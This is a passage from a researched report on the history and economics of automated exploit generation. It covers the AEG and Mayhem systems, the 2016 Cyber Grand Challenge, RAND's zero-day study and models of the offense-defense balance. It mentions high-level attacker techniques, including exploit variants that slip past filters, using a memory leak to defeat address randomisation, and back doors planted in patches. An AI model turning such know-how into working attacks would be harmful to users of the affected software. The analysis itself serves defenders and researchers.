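Another proposed use of AEG was to build filters that recognise an attack and block it before it reaches the program. Existing methods of generating filters needed examples of exploits, and AEG could supply them before any real attack took place. In one hour it produced 3,265 different exploits for a single flaw. An attacker could use such variants to get past a filter that recognises only one exact input, and a defender could use them to test whether a filter blocks them all.

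### Simple bugs and protected machines

According to the 2014 review, the systems were not yet "automatically churning out weapons-grade exploits". Most published results concerned fairly straightforward bugs that a program reaches within a few thousand lines of execution. Attackers typically want exploits for complicated bugs in large programs such as Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader. Charlie Miller's five-line fuzzer had found exploitable bugs in Adobe Reader by 2010, but Mayhem could not generally reach deep bugs in programs of that size in 2013. Microsoft's SAGE routinely found bugs in large applications, but the review describes automatic exploit generation for those bugs as an open challenge.

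Program size is an obstacle because each branch can double the number of routes through the code. Ten branches give up to 1,024 routes, and thirty give up to about a billion. AEG and Mayhem skipped routes that seemed unlikely to lead to an exploitable flaw, which helped with small utilities but did not remove the exponential growth. The systems also handled only a few kinds of flaw, mainly the kind in the image library. They did not cover use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has released, and which attackers also often exploited.

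Some specialists doubted that the approach would ever be practical for many kinds of software. Heelan (2012), in *SMT Solvers for Software Security*, summarised a paper he had written with Vanegue and Rolf Rolles. They thought the solvers were capable enough, but that researchers still lacked good models of exploit development. The Carnegie Mellon group was more optimistic, pointing out that eight years earlier such methods could analyse only a single library call.

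Meanwhile, operating systems had acquired protections that made even simple flaws harder to exploit. Data execution prevention stops a program from running code from memory it can write to, so an attacker cannot simply send in instructions for the machine to run. Address space layout randomisation puts a program's parts at unpredictable places in memory, so the attacker does not know where to direct the program after taking control. If there are 65,536 equally likely places, a guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

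AEG and Mayhem did not attempt to bypass either protection. Cha and colleagues wrote that the protections would probably stop the exploits Mayhem generated. A skilled attacker often gets round randomisation by using a second flaw that reveals memory locations. An automatic system would have to find both flaws and combine them, when it could barely find one in a large program. The protections therefore made these systems' exploits less useful to attackers.

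The gap was not the same everywhere. In 2011 Edward Schwartz and colleagues had presented Q, which automatically adapted existing exploits to get past both protections. It worked for most programs that kept at least 20 kilobytes of code at a fixed memory address, as many Windows and Linux programs then did. The protections also do nothing against flaws that do not involve overwriting memory. Mayhem found one such flaw that let an attacker run commands through a media program.

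Even so, the protections gave defenders an advantage that patches do not, because they work against flaws nobody has found and cover many programs at once. Machines without them are much worse off. In his later doctoral thesis, *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, Heelan thinks the method he used in 2009 works in some settings with few protections, such as cheap internet-connected devices, but is not a reasonable route to real-world automatic exploits. Public fuzzing also hardly reaches the software in many such devices, so an attacker with an automatic exploit system would have had the most to gain there.

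Progress on harder targets was slow. In August 2025, Kurmus and colleagues wrote that finding bugs in the Linux kernel was cheap and fast, but that turning one into an exploit was expensive and took highly skilled people. Most of the systems they surveyed automated only part of the process. Their judgement concerns tools built on program analysis and predates the language-model agents of 2026.

### Whether anyone used such systems in attacks

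None of the surveys consulted names a criminal group or government that used an automatic exploit generator of this kind in an attack. Kurmus and colleagues write that attackers have increasingly automated parts of exploitation over three decades, but they could mean much simpler tools. According to the 2014 review, exploit generation in practice was mostly manual.

Governments were interested in these systems. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, helped pay for both AEG and Mayhem. The arms makers Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman also supported AEG, and the US Army contributed to Mayhem. Brumley's slides for a talk, *Automatically Identifying Exploitable Bugs*, listed both offence and defence among the possible uses for the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. The 2014 review calls exploits "a new type of ammunition"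 and says that generating them faster could affect what a nation is able to do. Outside the US, *Automatic Polymorphic Exploit Generation for Software Vulnerabilities*, by Wang, Su and colleagues, described a comparable system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. None of this shows that anyone used such a system operationally. DARPA also had a public use for the technology in its Cyber Grand Challenge, where Mayhem was among the winning systems, according to *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017).

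The surveys are poorly suited to detecting secret use, because an intelligence agency has no reason to send its methods to a journal. *A Systematic Literature Review on Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (Bui, Iannone and colleagues, 2025) selected 66 peer-reviewed papers from 1,206 search results, and only twelve of the 66 were on automatic exploit generation in the narrow sense. Bui and colleagues could list only 11 tools that anyone can download. They suggest that some researchers withheld their tools for fear of helping malicious users and that others had only rough prototypes. Researchers in 54 of the 66 studies called their tools fully automatic, but the reviewers could not check this without access to the tools.

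Attacks themselves provide little evidence either. Investigators may recover the input that an attacker sent, but it often looks the same whether a person or a program wrote it. Companies that do such work for clients also disclose little. ForAllSecure, the company behind Mayhem, says in *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* that most of its projects involve software it cannot discuss publicly. Outsiders cannot tell whether those projects are all defensive.

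The lack of reported use is better evidence about criminals than about intelligence agencies, because criminals sell their tools, quarrel and get arrested, so their use is more likely to become public. To take invented numbers, suppose there was initially a 50% chance that a certain state used such a system, and a 5% chance that the public would have found out if it had. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 49%. For a criminal group with the same initial estimate but a 60% chance of exposure, it should fall to about 29%.

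Exploit prices are indirect evidence on the same question. If a secret system had made exploits for phones and browsers cheap to produce, and its owners had sold them, prices should have fallen, but by 2024 they had risen. A state that kept the system and its exploits to itself, though, would not have affected prices.

Kurmus and colleagues think the balance of benefit and harm depends mostly on whether the research is public. Public research makes attackers' work easier, but it also lets defenders see which attacks are possible, test their protections and fix the most exploitable flaws first. They recommend that researchers publish exploits only for flaws that have a fix or that the software's maintainers were warned about well in advance. Brumley's group largely worked this way, so vendors learned in 2008 that their staggered updates were a risk, and the researchers told the developers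 of two programs about the new flaws Mayhem had found in them.

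## The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

Brumley's group had automated parts of the work of attacking software, often with some human help. DARPA wanted to see whether a machine could do the whole job alone, including repairing the software. More than 100 teams entered its Cyber Grand Challenge, the first public contest of its kind. In the final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven machines spent just over nine hours attacking one another's software and defending their own.

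### Seven machines and 82 flawed programs

Each finalist had built a cyber reasoning system, which finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. The teams had qualified in 2015 by working through 131 programs in 24 hours. The organisers disqualified any team they caught helping its machine, according to *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) by Trail of Bits, a security company that took part. For the final, the organisers also cut the systems off from every outside network, and a robotic arm carried data out on discs.

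The organisers wrote 82 small network services for the final, each with at least one deliberate flaw. The competing systems received them only as executables. The services ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest. A DECREE program cannot store files and can make only seven kinds of request to the operating system, compared with hundreds on Linux. Shellphish, a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote in the hacker magazine Phrack that this simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest possible (*Cyber Grand Shellphish*, 2017).

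The finalists mostly used techniques that were already public. Shellphish reports that all seven ran AFL, the free fuzzer. Its own system, Mechanical Phish, switched to symbolic execution whenever AFL got stuck, then gave AFL the resulting input to continue from. Other components tried to turn crashes into exploits and to rewrite the program so that exploits would fail. ForAllSecure, the company founded by Brumley's group, entered a much-extended version of Mayhem. Brumley (2018) reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that Mayhem found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution, though symbolic execution had often led the fuzzer to the right part of the code.

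The final had 96 rounds of at least five minutes each. All seven systems started with identical copies of a service, and in any round a system could submit exploits against its rivals or a patched replacement for its own copy. An exploit counted only if it controlled two specified values inside the processor when the program crashed, or read four bytes from a secret area of memory. The organisers gave every patched program to all the other teams, so that no system could rely on a poor patch going uninspected.

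### What a patch could cost

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they and the other organisers designed the scoring. In each round, a system's score for one service was

100 × availability × security × attack.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the service's functions or made it use more than about 5% extra time or memory. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the service in that round and 1 if any did. Attack was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the system exploited. A system that installed a patch scored nothing for that service for one round. The organisers let rivals inspect the patch during that round, and meant the lost points to reflect the cost of downtime to a real business.

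Suppose one service shrinks pictures and contains the image library's flaw. The defending system has no exploit of its own, so its attack value is 1.

| State of the service in one round | Availability | Security | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program, no successful attack | 1 | 2 | 200 |
| Original program, a rival exploits it | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Being replaced | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Patched, works as before | 1 | 2 | 200 |
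| Patched, but much slower | 0.4 | 2 | 80 |
| Patched, but broken | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The defender loses 100 points to the attack. The slow patch stops the attack, but the defender loses 120 points and would have done better to leave the flaw in place. The same is true of any patch that reduces availability below one half. Even with a perfect patch, the defender loses 200 points while the system installs it, so the patch has to prevent successful attacks in two rounds to recover them.

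### Mayhem's win and its breakdown

DARPA (2016) awarded $2 million to Mayhem, $1 million to Xandra, a system built by the software company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, and $750,000 to Mechanical Phish. But the scores were close, and a machine that did nothing could have come third. The blogger fuzyll (2016) analysed DARPA's data and estimated that such a machine would have scored 258,500. Shellphish, the team that built Mechanical Phish, estimated 255,678. Both estimates assume that an exploit which worked on any contestant would also have worked on the idle machine. Neither can account for exploits that failed because every rival had already patched.

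| System | Final score | Services it exploited | Its services that rivals exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| *A machine that did nothing (estimates)* | *255,678–258,500* | *0* | *up to 20* |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

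Mayhem did nothing useful for much of the contest. It began to slow down around round 30 and made its last successful attack in round 49, according to *CGC Wrapup Video* (Nighswander, 2017), a message from one of its builders. Vamosi interviewed the team about the breakdown on *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, ForAllSecure's own show. They had noticed that Mayhem was sending nothing and asked DARPA to let them restart it. DARPA checked its own equipment, found no fault and refused, and the team was convinced it had lost. The team never established the cause, though officials told them that Mayhem had been trying to submit work for rounds that were already over.

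Mayhem won by 8,006 points, having built its lead early. After round 49, fuzyll's figures put its score for each round within about 20 points of the idle machine's, except in the last. Mayhem had patched only ten programs, so nearly all its services kept running at full speed, and few of them came under attack.

### Why patching lost points

The seven systems together exploited 20 of the 82 services, and in at least five of those they found flaws the services' authors had not intended, according to a summary by the organiser Chris Eagle quoted in *DARPA CGC Recap* (Stortz, 2017). *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), a research paper on adding human help to such systems, gives 20 of 87, but the organisers' count is 82. In the qualifier, where a crash was enough, teams had crashed about 70% of the programs. The rate dropped to 24% partly because writing an exploit is much harder than causing a crash,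 and partly because of faults in the machines. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits, partly because a leftover line of test code made it skip every service built from several programs.

Shellphish had expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the services, so it programmed Mechanical Phish to patch everything once. The system produced patches for 78 of the 82 services, then withdrew ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. In earlier tests, fewer than 2% of patches had failed in these ways. One patch seemed to slow all the other patched services on the same machine, so Mechanical Phish withdrew all its patches. Its score fell from 2,792 points in one round to 1,048 in the next.

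The team calculated that it had lost about 17,000 points to downtime after submitting patches. If Mechanical Phish had never patched, it would have scored 267,065 and come second. If it had patched each service only after attacking that service elsewhere, it would have scored 271,506 and won.

Yet Mechanical Phish's patches did protect its services. Rivals exploited fewer of them than of any other team's. If each service is counted once per round, rivals succeeded 68 times against Mechanical Phish and 160 times against Mayhem. At roughly 100 points each, Mayhem lost about 9,200 points to the 92 extra break-ins, much less than Mechanical Phish lost to downtime.

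fuzyll's totals also make it possible to estimate what flawless patching would have been worth. They imply that successful attacks would have cost the idle machine about 25,900 points. Replacing all 82 services once would have cost about 16,400. Patching everything could therefore have paid, but only if the patches went in early, stopped nearly every attack and hardly ever damaged the service. Automatic patching in 2016 was fast enough for this but not reliable enough.

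Some observers blamed the scoring. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey of ways to measure defence, cites the contest as a warning that reducing security to one number can reward undesirable behaviour. It allows that the result may instead have fairly reflected patching that was not yet ready. fuzyll defended the design, arguing that an idle machine did well because the problem was hard and the systems were incomplete. Price and colleagues accept that teams might have had more reason to patch if the organisers had launched their own attacks, as they had in the qualifier.

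The organizers hoped the limits on time and memory would push teams to repair individual flaws instead of adding general protections. Because the programs were so small, the organizers padded each one with useless data and calculations to leave some room for changes. Teams found and removed the padding, then used the freed time and memory to add general protections.

Brumley's group had warned in 2008 about exploits made from patches, but teams made little use of their rivals' patches in the contest, even though every system received every patch within minutes. Teams could add code to their patches that crashed or clogged an opponent's analysis tools, and Shellphish knew of no team that risked a thorough analysis. The organisers found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that another team's patch had introduced by accident. Some teams planted back doors in their patches in case a rival copied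 them.

### Against people

The next day Mayhem entered DEF CON's own hacking contest against 14 human teams, some of the best in the world. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge for DARPA, had said that anything better than last place would be shocking. Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, just behind the next team's 73,368. The winners, a Carnegie Mellon team that included some of Mayhem's builders, scored 113,555. Brumley, who was both the head of ForAllSecure and the winning team's faculty mentor, says Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days.

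The comparison was imperfect, since some conditions favoured people and another favoured Mayhem. This contest used about a dozen very hard programs, which suited people better than the 82 easier ones had. The organisers' network records also listed the sender and receiver the wrong way round. People noticed at once, but Mayhem could not process the records until its team captain spent a night correcting the problem, as he told Vamosi in a later episode. The rules allowed such help, so Mayhem did not compete entirely on its own.

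Mayhem did surprise its opponents once. A member of the winning team had found a bug that let an attacker write a single zero in the wrong place, and was struggling to exploit it when Mayhem attacked his team with a working exploit for the same bug. Human teams also copied Mayhem's patches. They inspected one another's patches for back doors, but they knew Mayhem had not been built to plant any.

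### What real defenders lack

DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) described the contest's final as proof in principle that defence at machine speed is possible. An organiser quoted in Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Win Attests to Benefits of Automated Security in DARPA Competition* (2016) gave some support for this, describing a system that analysed a program new to it, found it vulnerable and patched it within five minutes. Outside the contest, there are often further delays after a patch is written.

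The contestants could install a patch in minutes because they controlled the machines that needed it. The image library's volunteers control neither the phones nor the clinic's X-ray viewer, so they can only publish a new version and wait. Contestants also didn't need anyone's approval. A contestant whose patch broke a service lost points, whereas a hospital that breaks its X-ray viewer may have to send patients home. Each contestant had only one copy of each service to update, with no older versions in use and no other company's product built on it.

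Some real defenders come closer to these conditions than others. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* points out that DARPA modelled the contest on software as a service, where a company runs a program on its own servers and can watch how customers use it. Such a company controls its machines and has few copies to track down, though it must still make sure a patch does not harm its customers. GrammaTech suggested a different test, in which people run the software on their own computers, as the clinic does, and its maker learns much less about how they use it.

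The contest was also easier for attackers than the real world. They knew where every target was, could try ten times a round against each service and faced no penalty for failing. But real attackers do not need the three advantages that the contest gave defenders. Once an exploit works, they can use it on any unpatched machine they can reach. If both sides had adapted the 2016 systems for real-world use, attackers would have kept more of the systems' speed than defenders.

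### After the contest

Neither side could do so directly. GrammaTech noted that the simplified operating system made the machines useless if they escaped "into the wild". Walker had predicted in *Machine vs. Machine*, a talk given after the first year, that the first generation would not be able to defend working networks. After the final, according to the Department of Defense's news report *DARPA*, he said that the bugs were simpler than real ones and that a huge amount of engineering remained.

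ForAllSecure did some of that work and turned Mayhem into a commercial product for testing software. Wired's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon* reports that the Pentagon became a user. A 2018 government report found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons systems tested over five years. Wired judged that Mayhem could not fully replace human bug finders, and Brumley presented it as a way for them to get more done. Such testing lets people check a repair before they install it, so it avoids the failures that lost Mechanical Phish so many points.

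Shellphish published all of Mechanical Phish, including the parts that write exploits and patches, so attackers could download it as easily as defenders. The team called it a "glorified research prototype" that could handle ordinary Linux programs only if they made very few kinds of request to the operating system. Anyone using it against real targets would have had to extend it considerably, and the contest's records cannot show whether an attacker later did.

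DARPA also released the code that the systems had produced, and researchers can get the programs, scores and tools for free from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive. Trail of Bits rewrote the programs to run on Linux, and GrammaTech adapted them for other common processors. DARPA ran a similar contest from 2023 to 2025, which scored repairs more highly than proofs that a flaw existed.

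## RAND's zero-day collection and whether finding flaws disarms attackers

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, all seven machines searched the same 82 small programs, so a patch had a fair chance of removing a flaw that a rival was about to use. Real software is far larger, and defenders do not know which of its flaws attackers already have. Automated discovery protects people only if it removes flaws that attackers hold or would have found.

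Suppose attackers hold 20 flaws in the image library and similar software, and defenders repair 1,000 flaws, including 4 of those 20. The attackers have lost a fifth of their stock, even though only 0.4% of the repairs affected anything they had. The share of the stock lost is the important figure here, but measuring it requires access to an attacker's collection.

### Inside a private collection

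Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied one such collection for RAND, an American policy research institute, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. It contained 207 exploits, for products from 64 vendors, that a private research group had built or bought between 2002 and 2016. Some members of the group, which the study calls BUSBY to conceal its identity, had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so the collection is a reasonable stand-in for what a capable state might have. But it comes from only one group, and the data omit another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share. RAND calls the flaws zero-days because they had no public patch when BUSBY got them, whether or not anyone used them in an attack.

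Ablon and Bogart checked whether anyone else had since published or patched each flaw. Using the 127 exploits with good enough dates, they estimate that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after its discovery. A quarter lasted less than about eighteen months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. The exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. One development team told RAND that it preferred its flaws to disappear after eighteen months so that it could keep selling new exploits.

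Some flaws disappeared without anyone noticing them, because developers happened to rewrite the code. Others will never go away, because the maker no longer maintains the product.

RAND's best-known figure is its yearly rediscovery rate. In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the collection. For 90-day intervals, the median was 0.87%, and over fourteen years about 40% of the exploits became public. Ablon and Bogart warn that people can make rediscovery look common or rare by choosing the interval.

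The yearly figure may also be somewhat low. If an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average and the risk of discovery is constant, about 13% or 14% of the stock should be lost each year, more than twice the published rate. Part of the difference is probably because the published rate is a median, and a few years of heavy losses raise an average but hardly affect a median. The two figures are also based on different sets of exploits. The larger set, used for the yearly rate, includes some exploits whose fate RAND could not establish.

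BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a fully working exploit. It finished 71% of its exploits within 31 days and nearly a third within a week, but 10% took more than 90 days and one took 955. Some of the longest times include idle periods, because a developer might put a difficult flaw aside until a customer asked for it. The median excludes the time spent finding the flaw, which people in the trade told RAND is usually longer.

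By these figures, even perfect automated exploit generation would have saved a group like BUSBY only about three weeks on an exploit that then lasted for years. Saving three weeks matters far more to someone attacking a flaw that already has a patch, because more machines install the patch each day.

When outsiders found one of BUSBY's flaws, the group did not necessarily lose the whole exploit. Many exploits combine several flaws, and the discovery of one can disable the exploit until its owner finds a substitute, which may be easy or very hard.

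Some of RAND's interviewees were not worried about losing flaws to defenders. One researcher said, "I have never cursed a bug bounty for foiling my plans." One team said that others found its flaws less than once a year. This is probably because the two sides search differently, since some private groups take pride in never using automated tools. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private developers who want to stay ahead of fuzzers and bug hunters should look at the most complex parts of a program.

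Nearly all of this happened before Google started its free fuzzing service in 2016, and all of it before language models could read code well. The study therefore measures the slow progress an earlier generation of defenders made in disarming one skilled group.

### Why another study found more overlap

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates of rediscovery using a different kind of evidence. They searched developers' records of serious flaws and counted those that at least two parties had reported independently.

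| Software | Years | Serious flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The table gives corrected figures. The first version put the range at 15% to 20%, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Later that month Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. Many of Chrome's apparent duplicates had come from Google's own fuzzers, or a single person, reporting the same flaw twice.

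Even the corrected rates probably miss some rediscoveries. Once a patch is out, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the count stops after a few weeks or months, and in some open-source projects it may stop after seven days. Records are also incomplete. Two parties found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

The two studies' results differ mainly because they started from different kinds of flaws. Herr and colleagues started with flaws that someone had reported to a developer, and checked whether anyone else had reported them too. Many such flaws are easy to find, and bounties attract many people with similar tools to the same products. RAND started with flaws that professionals had selected for use in attacks. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, fit this explanation. Its researchers independently rediscovered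 16.9% of the most severe flaws, but 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two severity grades.

The studies also covered different software. About 60% of RAND's exploits were for closed-source systems, mostly Microsoft's, while the other study covered open-source projects. Herr and colleagues accept that such differences explain much of the gap, but still doubt that the rate of rediscovery within 90 days could be under 1%. In their data, the rate within three months reached 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

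RAND's figure is closer to what defenders need to know because it measures how much of an attacker's stock the public found. The higher rates may be a better guide to less skilled attackers, who use the same tools as bounty hunters and stop at the first thing that works. In a leak of exploits from the US National Security Agency (NSA), someone else had already found and used one of five serious vulnerabilities, and the vendor had patched it. That is 20%, but five flaws are too few to establish a rate, and outsiders do not know what share of the agency's stock leaked.

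### Whether the stock runs out

Low overlap between the flaws defenders find and those attackers hold would matter less if software eventually ran out of flaws. Defenders could then disarm attackers by continuing to find and fix flaws, without knowing which ones the attackers held. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for evidence that software was running out of flaws and found very little.

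If repairs use up the supply, people should find fewer and fewer flaws in a given version of a program as it ages. Rescorla tested this on Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, using a public database of vulnerabilities. None of the four showed a statistically clear decline. He then grouped 1,391 flaws from a wider set of programs by the year in which developers had introduced them. Of the years from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear decline. Even when he chose assumptions that favoured the usefulness of repairs, the stock took about three years to halve. (The paper gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another.)

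Rescorla also questioned whether a researcher who finds a flaw should disclose it at all. Disclosure has a cost, because attackers learn about the flaw while many machines are still unpatched. Call the harm from these attacks *C*(public). If the researcher stays silent and no attacker ever finds the flaw, it does no harm. If an attacker does find it, he uses it secretly for a while, causing harm *C*(private), and then it becomes public anyway. If *p* is the chance that an attacker finds it, disclosure reduces the expected harm only when

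*p* × (*C*(private) + *C*(public)) > *C*(public).

If *p* is 40%, RAND's figure for fourteen years, the secret attacks would have to do more than one and a half times as much harm as the public ones. If *p* is 5.76%, its figure for one year, they would have to do more than sixteen times as much. These figures are only rough substitutes for the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, because RAND measured discovery by the public. Rescorla added that most people would prefer harm later to harm now, even if somebody were certain to find the flaw again.

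Rescorla thought secret attacks would do less harm than public ones, because few people know about the flaw and using it widely would reveal it. In a mailing-list exchange with him, Birger Toedtmann objected that the model overlooked automated, large-scale attacks. A worm lets a single attacker reach many machines before anyone can react. Rescorla noted that automatic patching would make disclosure more attractive by reducing *C*(public), and that disclosure would become less attractive if attackers learned to build attacks from patches faster. By his reasoning, disclosing the image library's flaw could be good for the phones, which update overnight, but bad for the clinic.

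In 2006 Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* with better data on one system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced 140 vulnerabilities through seven and a half years of the operating system's source code, working out which version had introduced each one and when the developers had repaired it. Of the 140, 87 were already present in the first version they studied.

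People reported these 87 old flaws at a falling rate, and the decline was statistically strong. Ozment and Schechter counted 55 reported over the first seven releases, roughly three and a half years, and 32 over the next eight. The stock shrank slowly, with the median old flaw surviving for at least 2.6 years after the study began, even though developers were looking hard for flaws.

It is hard to draw firm conclusions from either study because neither could measure how hard people were searching. The number of flaws found can fall because few remain or because people have lost interest. It can also stay steady while fewer flaws remain, if more people search each year. OpenBSD was also a favourable case. Ozment and Schechter picked it partly because, if even OpenBSD had shown no decline, less careful projects presumably would not either. The decline they found does not show that less careful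 projects improve too.

A later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, gives some support to the more hopeful view. They extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They found fewer remaining flaws in both over time, but no sign that today's developers necessarily write safer code. The stock of flaws shrinks only if developers fix them faster than new code adds them.

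Such studies can count only the flaws found before they end. Their Firefox data stop in 2020, and a language model has since found hundreds more flaws in the browser. Rescorla was too pessimistic about a well-maintained system such as OpenBSD, but the evidence does not show that any large program is close to running out of flaws.

### One flaw against many repairs

People often say that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. Security researcher Ross Anderson expressed this idea mathematically. As Rescorla summarises it, having many flaws that are each hard to find favours the attacker, because finding one is much easier than finding them all.

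Suppose an attacker holds ten usable flaws, and defenders fix each with probability *f*, independently of the others. The attacker loses everything only if all ten are fixed, so he keeps at least one with probability 1 − *f*¹⁰. That probability is 99.9% if defenders fix half of all flaws, 65% if they fix 90%, and about 10% if they fix 99%. Over one year at RAND's rate of 5.76%, he has a 55% chance of losing none of the ten.

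This result depends heavily on two assumptions, that the repairs are independent and that one flaw is enough.

Repairs are not independent if both sides use the same tools. In the extreme case, the attacker found all ten flaws with one fuzzer, and the defenders find all ten if they run it for long enough and none otherwise. If there is a 90% chance that they run it for long enough, they still fix 90% of the flaws on average, but the attacker's chance of keeping at least one is 10%, compared with 65% if repairs were independent.

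An attack may also need more than one flaw. Suppose five of the ten let an attacker take control of a browser, and the other five let the attacker escape its sandbox. The attack needs at least one of each kind. If defenders have a 90% chance of fixing each flaw, independently of the others, the attacker has a 41% chance of keeping at least one flaw of a given kind, but only a 17% chance of keeping at least one of both kinds.

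| Situation | Chance he can still attack if defenders fix half | If they fix 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent repairs, one flaw is enough | 99.9% | 65% |
| Independent repairs, he needs one flaw of each kind | 94% | 17% |
| Defenders find all ten flaws or none | 50% | 10% |

Sharing tools helps defenders much less if the attacker has even one flaw from another source. Suppose he found nine flaws with the shared fuzzer and a tenth by reading the code. Defenders have a 99% chance of fixing each of the nine and a 10% chance of fixing the tenth. They fix 90% of his flaws on average, but he has a 91% chance of keeping at least one. BUSBY's competitors described something similar. Defenders in this position therefore gain more from a new way of searching than from more hours with the old one.

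Sandboxes and other barriers work on the second assumption. They force the attacker to have more flaws at once, though they remove none from the browser. Ablon and Bogart reach a similar conclusion from the small overlap they found. They advise defenders to assume that somebody will get in and to design systems that contain the damage.

### When both sides search harder

The discussion so far has treated the attacker's stock of flaws as fixed. When flaws become easier to find, both sides find more, and the effect on the balance between them is less obvious. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that growing investment on both sides can first help attackers and later help defenders. They found this pattern in simple models of software attacks and ground invasions, and thought it might apply to uses of AI that mostly scale up what people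 can already do.

Suppose a program has *N* = 10 flaws, and an attacker and the defenders each independently find any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use a flaw only if he finds it and the defenders do not, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). This probability is low when neither side searches much, because the attacker finds little, and highest when *p* is one half. It is low again when both sides find nearly everything, because the defenders have fixed almost every flaw the attacker finds. His chance of having at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))ᴺ.

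| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's chance with 10 flaws | With 100 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 63% |
| 10% | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 9% | 63% |

The table's numbers are invented, but they show how long the attackers' phase can last. With ten flaws, defenders are clearly better off once both sides find 99% of them. With a hundred, the attacker still has a better than even chance at 99%. Large programs with many flaws may therefore stay for a long time in the phase where more searching helps defenders little.

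The argument requires that the number of flaws be finite and that new code not replenish them too quickly. Evidence from OpenBSD gives this some support, but Rescorla's data give little. Defenders must also be able to find nearly all the flaws. Böhme and Falk's result implies that this becomes extremely expensive with fuzzing alone, but a new kind of tool could let defenders find many more flaws for the same money.

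The model also leaves out the patch gap, because it treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it. That is nearly true for the phones, but the clinic stays exposed for at least thirty days. Attackers also learn about flaws from patches, so finding more flaws can leave the clinic worse off even after the phones have started to benefit.

Finally, both sides' searches have to improve together. If defenders find 90% of ten flaws while attackers find only 10%, the attacker's chance of having a usable one is about 10%, compared with 61% when both find 90%. In 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a stronger tool first to create such a gap. If attackers get the tool first and the percentages are reversed, the attacker is almost certain to have a usable flaw.

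### Skills and organisation

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, a 2017 article in *International Security*, Rebecca Slayton argued that the balance makes sense only between particular opponents, not as a property of technology. Assessing it means comparing what each side stands to gain with what it has to spend, and the spending depends mostly on how well each organisation manages complicated technology. In her view, attackers have done well mainly because many defenders manage their systems badly and attackers often have simpler goals.

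Slayton's main case was Stuxnet, a worm that damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It relied on four Microsoft zero-days, as Ablon and Bogart mention, and is often cited to show how powerful such flaws are. But Slayton estimated that the operation very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders, because producing a precise physical effect through software is expensive. She added that both sides probably valued success so highly that cost hardly influenced their decisions.

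Stuxnet is an unusual case, and its true costs are secret. A criminal who only wants to lock a clinic's files and demand money needs to know far less about his target than Stuxnet's creators did. That fits Slayton's point about simpler goals, but it also means we can infer little about the cost of ordinary crime from an expensive act of sabotage.

Her argument also allows for technology to change the balance, since a tool can replace some of the skill an organisation would otherwise have to hire. BUSBY already had people who could write an exploit in three weeks, so a tool that writes exploits would have helped it little. An attacker without such people would gain much more. The clinic also lacks skilled people, but a tool that finds flaws doesn't help it much if nobody there can install the patches.

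## The time between disclosure and attack

Once a flaw is public, attackers race to use it before people install the patch. Time to exploit is the interval from disclosure or patch to the first known attack, and it seems to measure this race directly. Attackers now start about a week before the patch appears, according to the best-known figures.

### From the worms of 2003 to a negative average

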